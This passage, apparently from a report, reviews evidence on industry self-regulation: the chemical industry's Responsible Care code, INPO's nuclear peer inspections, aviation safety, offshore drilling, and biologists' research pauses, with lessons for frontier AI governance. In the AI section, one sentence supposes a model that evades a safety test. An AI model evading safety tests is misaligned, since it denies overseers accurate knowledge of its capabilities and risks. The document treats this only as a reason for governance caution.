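They again needed an instrument, and used the share of a company's toxic releases that was subject to compulsory air-pollution controls. A company that has to install pollution-control equipment anyway can join the code at little extra cost. The equipment burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant, so it should have little effect on whether a tank explodes. With this correction, membership cut accidents at member plants from an estimated 4.31 to 1.32 a year per 100 plants, or by 69%. For accidents that involved fires, explosions, leaks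 or breaches of safety rules related to the code, the reduction was 86%. Membership had no clear effect on fatal accidents considered separately.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The estimate implies that without the code, member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members had. The sample contained only 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), and the result was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. The result also depends heavily on a single instrument whose logic is disputable. Li and colleagues, who later used the same measure among several others, expected it to work in the opposite direction, because a company already paying for compulsory controls might not want to pay for a voluntary code as well.

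Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the code avoided losses of between $180 million and $800 million a year. The higher figure is based on about three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. The lower figure is based on about 0.7 fewer, which they found when they matched member plants with similar non-member plants instead of using the instrument. Both methods suggest that the code reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

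### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by noting that a company bears much of the cost of an accident itself, through damage to its plant, legal claims and higher insurance premiums. Toxic releases mostly harm other people, and many were unregulated, so reducing them might not save the company any money. Some accidents are also cheaper to prevent, because managers can do so by being more attentive and workers have good reason to cooperate, while a large cut in pollution usually requires new equipment.

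Companies may have needed a code to do something already in their interest because senior managers are easily distracted. Responsible Care made each chief executive sign a yearly report on safety, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressed those who were behind. On this explanation, the code worked as a reminder, which requires no heavy penalty but helps only where the company already stands to gain.

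Visibility is a less convincing explanation. Although an explosion attracts more attention than a gradual release, the government was publishing each factory's releases every year, so campaigners could see pollution too.

Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Companies' own costs therefore do not seem to fully explain the earlier benefit, because an accident was no cheaper in 2005 than in 1990. Li and colleagues suggest that the code helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Federal rules on managing hazardous processes, introduced in 1992, applied to members and non-members alike and could have closed the gap. However, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) note in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* that accidents had not fallen as much as supporters of such rules had predicted,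 which makes it less likely that the rules greatly improved non-members' safety.

A simpler possibility is that the early estimate was too high. The evidence is consistent with a modest reduction in accidents during the code's first decade, but it is too fragile to show that Responsible Care cut them by two-thirds.

### What outside certification changed

In 1996 the association introduced an optional review by people from other chemical companies, which checked whether a member had the right management systems but was not an audit. Criticism continued, and in June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Members had to get their first certificates between 2005 and 2007 and renew them every three years. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, as saying the programme had been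 "significantly changed" that year, and reports that the association was taking Lenox's research seriously.

This change allowed a better test than a simple comparison of members with non-members. Researchers could measure how much members' performance changed after 2005 and subtract the change among non-members over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between the two groups and of anything that affected both equally, such as a recession.

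*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. An earlier draft had reported that members' emissions fell after certification, but the published version does not include that finding. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect of certification on accidents.

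The accident result is the less informative of the two because there were so few accidents. In the 2014 version of the study, which used a larger sample, Li and colleagues had 150 accidents in 21,741 facility-years. Just over a third of these happened at member plants, which had none in 2004 or 2009. With numbers this small, certification could have prevented a fair share of accidents without the researchers detecting it. The association also refused to supply membership records, so the researchers had to assume that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 were members in between.

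Even so, the two studies suggest that the code needed more than outside checks. The checks probably fell short partly because auditors certified management systems, which a company can have without setting itself demanding targets. Certification may also have come too late. By 2002 the association recognised that American regulation had caught up with the code's requirements, so auditors may have been checking for things the law already required.

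### Evidence from other codes

Research on the environmental management standard ISO 14001, which included outside auditors from the start, is somewhat more encouraging. Li and colleagues cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006, which found that facilities improved their environmental performance after certification. Toffel found a larger benefit among early adopters, which resembles the possible early benefit of Responsible Care. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec as evidence that certified plants can pollute more than comparable uncertified ones.

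Companies' reasons for joining may explain part of the difference between the two codes. The chemical association also provided lobbying and public relations, so a company could join for these and accept Responsible Care as a condition of membership. ISO 14001 doesn't include such services, so a company that seeks the certificate wants either the management system or the customers who ask for the certificate.

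Researchers have also disagreed about whether the government's 33/50 programme worked. Li and colleagues list four studies that found it effective and three that did not. One of the three weighted emissions by their danger to health and found no reduction among participants in several key industries. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as with Canada's register of toxic releases. A study of Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary programme for American ski resorts, found no evidence that participants performed better than other resorts.

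These studies do not show that codes generally reduce harm, or that they never do. The results for Responsible Care and pollution are the most consistent, and they give no good reason to think the code reduced pollution. That finding applies mainly to a code whose standards were vague and whose association did not punish breaches.

### Events too rare to count

These comparisons require large numbers of similar events. Accidents are so rare that they provide little information about any one company, so King and Lenox did not use them to measure performance. The accident studies pooled data from thousands of plants and still had barely enough.

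Disasters are much harder to study. Suppose a plant outside a code has a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and the code halves that chance. Researchers would need to observe about 70 disasters over nearly a million plant-years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's sample covered about 1,700 plants a year. With a sample that size, the study would take more than 500 years, and both the technology and the code would change in that time.

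To test whether common accidents are a guide to rare ones, Elliott and colleagues matched records of everyday injuries and illnesses at 1,086 American chemical facilities with the same facilities' records of major accidents from 1996 to 2000. They found only weak evidence that facilities with good everyday safety had fewer major accidents. Some precautions against everyday injuries don't prevent major accidents. A guard rail, for example, prevents falls but doesn't stop pressure from building up in a tank.

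A good record on small accidents can mislead a company about its risk of a major one. BP had reduced injuries among its workers before an explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The panel that investigated safety at BP's American refineries concluded that the company had mistaken its falling injury rate for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Researchers who compared members and non-members of an industry code only by their injury rates could likewise wrongly conclude that the code had made its members' processes safer.

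An industry may also have no non-members to study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries, almost every company typically adopts a code at about the same time. Researchers can then compare the industry only with its own past, when its technology and the laws it faced were different.

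## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling

In nuclear power and commercial aviation, nearly every company takes part in the industry's safety bodies, and disasters are rare, so most of the evidence comes from the histories of single organisations. The best known of these organisations is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American utilities inspect one another's reactors.

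### How INPO works

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities founded INPO that December. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 presidential commission report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked around 2010, when its members were 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites.

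INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Nobody from the utility under review could take part. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real startups and shutdowns. INPO avoided checklists in its reports because it did not want managers to make ticking boxes their goal.

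INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It gave the results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, who had to reply with a plan for fixing each problem. It posted lessons useful to other plants on a private website without naming the plant.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a closed room and revealed every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, the best grade, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and named no others. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other companies could also lend staff to a struggling plant.

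Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the utilities, covers damage to a plant and the cost of replacing its electricity, and it charged less for plants with good INPO grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover. Most trade associations can't use expulsion as a deterrent because it does a company too little harm, and NEIL helps to solve this problem. However, NEIL insures a utility's own losses, and a federal law limits what operators owe the public after an accident. The premium therefore mainly reflects the part of the risk that the company would bear anyway.

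The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can fine their owners or close them, backs up INPO's oversight. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the two stayed separate. From August 1990 the NRC required its resident inspectors to read INPO's report on their plant, but the inspectors could not keep a copy or use the report as the basis for regulatory action.

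INPO defended this secrecy by arguing that utilities would be less candid if the public could read the reports, and would aim to meet the legal minimum rather than exceed it. But secrecy also kept safety information from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC dropped a planned public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, and has at times faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

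### The test at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, was a test of what INPO could do when peer pressure failed. According to the oil spill commission, the NRC closed the plant in response to INPO's concerns, and several executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's harsh criticism. INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a chronology of a slower process in a January 1988 letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's directors. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

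INPO first told the chief executive about declining performance at Peach Bottom after an inspection in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5 and called its standards "unacceptably low". According to the commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. INPO inspected again in late 1986 and raised the grade to 4 because some areas had improved.

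The NRC ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company running the plant had hired a few months earlier to make its control room more professional. The engineers told the company's managers, got no result, and went to the NRC. People interviewed later described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

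INPO had correctly identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but it hadn't discovered the sleeping or forced the company to change. It had more influence afterwards, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. In August 1987 Pate told the directors' committee that improvements under the company's recovery plan were "not likely to be sustained". The NRC also rejected the company's claim that the plant, not head office, was mainly at fault. In September INPO returned the grade to 5. When the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company gave way.

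In his January letter, Pate directly blamed head office and complained that nobody there had been held accountable for the failure. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter contained no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The chronology also lists the company's reported loss from the shutdown as $58 million.

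INPO's diagnosis was too well informed for the company to dismiss as ignorant, and the NRC imposed the penalty. This resembles the enforcement pyramid, in which persuasion works because harsher measures can follow. But at this plant, persuasion continued for more than two years even though it was failing. The episode may have made INPO's later warnings more effective. In 1988 the owner of the Hatch nuclear plant voluntarily shut it down after an INPO evaluation, a step that NRC staff called prudent in a memorandum (NRC, 1988).

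### Plant safety before and after

American reactors became safer by most available measures. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly over three decades and that "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. Reactors also ran more reliably, producing about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 91% in 2010. No site had received a 5, the worst grade, since the late 1980s, but INPO awards the grades itself, so better grades could also reflect more lenient grading.

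The NRC also changed its oversight over the same period, tightening its rules after Three Mile Island and later improving its inspections. In the mid-1980s a series of equipment failures disabled a system that supplies cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, less than two years after an NRC team had inspected the plant's management controls. The NRC replaced that type of inspection with a detailed examination of particular safety systems, from their design to their testing.

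Technology also improved, and staff gained experience. The industry standardised designs and procedures, and because it hardly expanded after 1979, its staff had decades to learn how to run the existing reactors. INPO contributed to some of these changes, including better control rooms and training, so technology is only partly a rival explanation to INPO's work.

Owners also had a financial reason to prevent breakdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing. This incentive grew stronger from the 1990s, when many states opened electricity generation to competition. It, rather than INPO's work, could explain much of the rise in output and the fall in emergency shutdowns.

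Some of INPO's work replaced government inspections. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981. From 1982 it cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar but more comprehensive ones. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO in this way by 1991.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the American nuclear industry an "unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since its inspectors found real faults and utilities had reasons to fix them. Nobody can say how much, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors ran for a combined total of roughly 3,000 years between 1980 and 2010. Even if each reactor had carried a one in 3,000 chance of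 a meltdown every year, the chance of seeing none in that period would have been more than one in three.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse found, by chance, a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes a hole 20 to 30 square inches in area that ran through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, held in the reactor's high-pressure water. Boric acid leaking from the nozzles had eaten away the steel. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that the leak had gone unchecked for more than four years. INPO's teams had probably inspected the plant at least twice in that time.

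The regulator missed the leak as well. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, explains that in 1993 the industry considered this kind of damage and judged it unlikely, because operators would notice a leak before much steel was lost. The NRC agreed. A second layer of oversight adds much less protection when it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the first. An NRC task force later concluded that the damage was preventable and faulted the agency, the plant and the industry. It made 51 recommendations to the agency alone, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

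After the discovery, INPO wrote a confidential report that was leaked to the New York Times. INPO told utilities that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that other plants might have the same problem (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). This was a frank conclusion for an industry body to reach about its members, but INPO reached it only after the steel had been lost.

INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), was formed in response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It held its founding meeting in Moscow in 1989 and adopted INPO's method of peer review. But its members answered to different national regulators of varying strength, and no international agency could close a plant that ignored WANO's advice.

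Before 2011, WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff operated a plant and largely ignored whether its design could survive an extreme event. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. The tsunami knocked out the emergency power, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, a WANO member, had estimated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but had not raised its defences. WANO's reviews had given the company little reason to consider a higher wall, though a wider review might not have persuaded it to build one. WANO later added emergency preparation and some design questions to its reviews and made them more frequent.

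### Incident reports and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Airlines share a reputation too, since passengers frightened by one company's crash may stop flying with any of them. Aviation's main advantage over nuclear power is learning from large numbers of small failures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites European Union rules that require organisations to report certain occurrences and authorities to exchange the information.

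Other reports are voluntary. In the United States, a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can describe the mistake to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This rewards people for disclosing errors that no inspector would have seen. The reports don't show how common a problem is, because people report only what they notice and choose to mention.

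The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which began work in the late 1990s, uses accident and incident data to choose safety measures. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA. Analysts sort accidents by cause and estimate how much each possible measure would reduce the risk. Members then agree which measures to adopt and track the results. The team set out to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the FAA credits it with helping to cut that risk by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying at less than one in 98 million.

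Flying had been getting safer for decades before the team was formed. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the risk per flight fell by more than 95%. Federal rules also contributed to the later gains. One of the team's remedies was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and in 2000 the FAA made that equipment compulsory for airliners. The team may have sped up adoption, but the team's separate effect is as hard to measure as INPO's.

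### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve technical data on its behalf. In 2011 *Changing Business as Usual* praised this arrangement at Boeing as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". By then the FAA had given Boeing a larger role, letting the company select and manage the employees who acted for the regulator.

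Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the full change, and the pilots' manuals did not describe the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

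The engineers who acted for the FAA had the necessary expertise, but Boeing paid them and was in a hurry to compete with an Airbus aircraft. INPO also uses industry experts, but it never lets a utility's staff inspect their own plants. Aviation's reporting systems could not make up for the weak oversight of Boeing, because pilots cannot report a danger in software they don't know exists. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chooses.

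### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started one of the largest marine oil spills in history. The presidential commission that investigated laid much of the blame on weak federal rules, which relied heavily on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group. Industry officials told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

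*Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), a chapter in a book edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, describes how the American Petroleum Institute (API) delayed stricter regulation. In 1991 the federal regulator proposed requiring every operator to have a programme for managing safety and environmental risks. API asked for time to write its own standard, published it in 1993, and then argued until 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, that following it should remain voluntary. The regulator made such programmes compulsory in October 2010. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

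The commission wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO. Both industries faced rare but enormous accidents, and both had the money and expertise for serious inspections. In either industry, one company's disaster could damage all the others. Because the government owned the seabed, it could also refuse a lease to any oil company that stayed out, a power it lacked over nuclear plants. The commission asked for rigorous audits by the new body's own staff and borrowed experts, and suggested that companies report their scores to their directors and insurers. It insisted that the body be separate from API.

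The commission also listed obstacles. Drilling companies ranged from global oil groups to small independents, and they used more varied technology than nuclear plants did. They feared that working together would expose trade secrets to competitors and lead to antitrust claims. But the commission pointed out that before Three Mile Island the nuclear utilities had been fragmented too, each behaving "like an 'island unto itself'".

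In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units. The table compares it with INPO.

| | INPO, about 2010 | Center for Offshore Safety, about 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A board made up mainly of utility chief executives | API approves the board members, charter and annual plans |
| Members | All 26 utilities with reactors | 18 companies, in an industry with about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors |
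| Checking | Its own teams and borrowed experts inspect every site | It accredits outside firms, which audit the operators |
| Publicity | Grades revealed to all chief executives, not to the public | Pooled safety data, published without tying results to companies |
| Federal regulator | Inspects plants independently | Relies mainly on audit reports, but can inspect or order extra audits |

The Center did improve the audits. Auditors in the first round used such different methods that the regulator could not tell how well many of the safety programmes were working. Once the regulator required auditors with the Center's accreditation, reports became more consistent. But auditors still worked through a checklist instead of focusing on the most dangerous operations. In the third round, which covered 52 safety programmes, more than 60% of deficiencies fell under the same five headings as before,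 including hazard analysis and the condition of equipment. Half of all deficiencies arose because companies had not put their written policies into practice.

*Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* argues that API gained influence after the disaster because it now helped to supervise the rules as well as write them. The rules gave the regulator no enforcement tools against the Center and did not require auditors to be independent of the operators they audited. The regulator mostly penalized companies that missed paperwork deadlines. It published little about the results and never established whether better audits had led to fewer accidents.

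The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) recommended making the Center independent of API and membership compulsory. The Center's director replied in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) that the Center had already carried out several of the report's recommendations. The Center has few members, but it represents about 75% of the offshore industry by hours worked, according to World Oil (2022). The companies outside it may still include some of the riskiest.

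### What case histories can prove

Case histories are useful for testing claims about how a system works. The dated letters from Peach Bottom, for example, show who knew what, who ignored it and which penalty finally had an effect. A single failure can also disprove a general claim. Davis-Besse disproved the claim that peer inspection backed by a federal regulator will always catch serious damage.

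Case histories are weak evidence about why industry oversight succeeds or fails, and how often. The Center for Offshore Safety differs from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in independence, membership, inspections and technology, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. Writers also tend to choose industries with famous disasters or recoveries, so codes that failed without attracting attention may never be studied.

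Comparing two activities within one industry removes some of these differences. American electric utilities, which police their reactors through INPO, also had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that federal regulators left ash storage to this plan. In 2008 an ash dam in Tennessee collapsed, releasing more than a billion gallons. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors. This suggests that a strong regulator matters more than an industry's general character, though coal ash also frightened the public less than radiation did.

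### Conditions for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can make AI safer by using the companies' own expertise and resources, and they want to avoid placing excessive burdens on companies. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators.

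The cases support using the industry's expertise, provided the inspectors do not work for the company they are judging. INPO matched the industry's salaries and borrowed people who knew how reactors worked, which few public agencies could do. Boeing's engineers were just as knowledgeable, but unlike INPO's inspectors, they were judging their own employer.

These cases give less support to the idea that such bodies should avoid placing heavy burdens on members. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, even though its 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor, and utilities also lent it staff. The Center for Offshore Safety asked for much less, yet its fees and data-sharing requirements may have kept companies out. The consequences of not joining seem to matter more, and for a nuclear utility these included trouble with its insurer.

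These cases support the need for a regulator more strongly than any other conclusion. Philadelphia Electric changed in response to INPO's warnings only after the NRC had closed the plant, and the 737 MAX and offshore drilling show the danger of a regulator leaving too much of the checking to the industry. But a regulator is not enough if it overlooks the same problems as the industry, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

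AI resembles nuclear power in some ways. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that they share a reputation that one rare, highly publicised accident could ruin. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers who borrow from nuclear safety regulation are "quite optimistic" that proven methods will carry over. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives two reasons for caution: AI's abilities change quickly, so what a pre-release check needs to cover keeps changing, and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Because its technology keeps changing, AI is closer to offshore drilling than to a fleet of reactors that stayed much the same for decades.

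Frontier developers also compete with one another more than the utilities that founded INPO did. Most of those utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so an inspector on loan from one had few commercial secrets to take from another. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the benefits are clear. Airlines compete fiercely and still pool reports of near misses, but an airline reveals little to its rivals by reporting that a pilot misread an instrument. A developer that explains how its model evaded a safety test may also reveal what the model can do.

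## Case histories and compliance tests from the life sciences

Nuclear utilities and oil companies built their safety bodies after accidents, but biologists and their suppliers have several times tried to restrain themselves before any disaster. Only early restraint helps when the first accident would be irreversible. Researchers have agreed to stop certain experiments, and companies that make DNA have agreed to refuse certain orders.

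### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a modified microbe could escape and cause cancer in people. They asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice, and a small committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg took up the question. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off only the experiments it thought most dangerous until they could meet to assess the hazards.

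*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes Berg's later judgment that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" the pause. Berg had led the effort and nobody inspected the laboratories, so his judgment shows only that no breach came to light. It is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and the letter asked them to stop only until a meeting could be held.

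The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials came too, as did five delegates from the Soviet Union. The meeting agreed to resume most of the research, with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. According to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer voted against the recommendations. Cohen and Boyer had helped invent the technique.

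In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants. A scientist who had voted no at Asilomar now had to comply or lose the money. Martin Cline of the University of California lost some of his federal grants after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval. Companies that took no federal money could still choose whether to follow the rules.

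People living near the laboratories had no say at Asilomar, and the organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents examined them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The omission of weapons was more serious, because the Soviet delegates joined the consensus while their government was building a secret weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering.

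Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can keep a brief, narrow agreement with one another, but it provides no evidence that the agreement prevented harm, because the dangers proved smaller than the committee had feared and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years.

A later appeal, in which scientists called in 2015 for a pause on changing the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit, failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He had broken Chinese ministry rules and went to prison for three years, but Vermeer notes that other researchers had known of the work and had not stopped it. By then biology had many more laboratories, and one scientist willing to ignore the others could defeat the appeal.

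### The bird flu pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. A US advisory board asked journals to withhold the details, and the work caused a public outcry. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year in all.

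The signatories included the people doing the work, so there was little risk of a rival overtaking them. But they had stopped after the experiments that caused the alarm, and both papers appeared in full during the pause. The researchers also said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work, which suggests they hoped to prevent outside restrictions as well as reduce the danger.

When the researchers' own pause ended, laboratories with American funding had to wait for the US government to set its terms. In 2013, the government introduced a special review for grants funding this kind of research. In October 2014, after accidents with other pathogens at federal laboratories, it suspended new funding for such research on influenza and two coronaviruses for three years. This suspension lasted about three times as long as the researchers' pause, and those who wanted to continue could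 not vote to end it. It did not apply to research funded by others.

### The call not to build mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but living things use one form almost exclusively. As WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains, natural amino acids are almost all left-handed and natural sugars right-handed. A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has made, would have every molecule reversed.

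In December 2024, 38 scientists (by the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems might not stop them, and neither might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check, so they could spread through people, animals and crops. Institut Pasteur notes that many of these scientists had meant to develop such organisms themselves. Because they were giving up their own plans, their warning is harder to dismiss as hostility to the field.

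The call has held so far. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts thought creating one was still 10 to 30 years away. It is easy to hold back from work that nobody can yet do, so two years of compliance prove less than the seven months did in 1974, when laboratories could have carried on with their experiments.

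Official support for not creating mirror life has grown faster than support for the flu pause did. At a meeting in Paris in June 2025, the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee said that "research to create mirror life should not be pursued". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the US National Academies and the University of Manchester have also held meetings or talks on the risks. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risk, lists a joint statement by an American security group and a Chinese arms control association that mirror organisms "should never be created". It also lists a British government commitment to work on the risk.

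Binding rules have not followed yet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations for governments and funders. Its four leaders include the presidents of the European Research Council and of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An October 2026 news report from Ukraine, *Создание "зеркальных" организмов*, describes limits under discussion in the United States.

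The disagreement is over how much to prohibit. Single mirror molecules may make useful drugs because they last longer in the body, and few people want to ban them. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop where some participants saw a complete mirror organism as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine, while others thought nobody should ever make one. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argued for a few narrow prohibitions instead of sweeping global rules. A narrow prohibition is easier to agree on, but it lets the supporting research continue. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers expect that research to make mirror life cheaper and bring it within reach of more people. Someone will then have a reason to break a promise that is easy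 to keep today.

### The gene synthesis code

Laboratories can order genes from companies that make DNA to order, but someone who wanted to build a pathogen could use the same service. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the concern to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote the first screening software a few years later, and suppliers then formed consortia to agree on common practice.

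The main industry body for gene synthesis screening is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), founded in 2009. Its members check both the order and the customer. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and if it matches, they check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it before deciding whether to ship. The consortium's code also sets common rules on what counts as a match, who inside the company must review it and which records to keep. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes the early adoption of screening to concerns about misuse, reputation and regulation.

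Two other conditions helped. According to Loke, four companies held 80% of the market, so a few managers could settle the matter. Large pharmaceutical companies, which bought a lot of DNA and had their own reputations to protect, also pressed their suppliers to screen. Both conditions fit the theory that codes work better when an industry has a few large companies and when buyers reward members.

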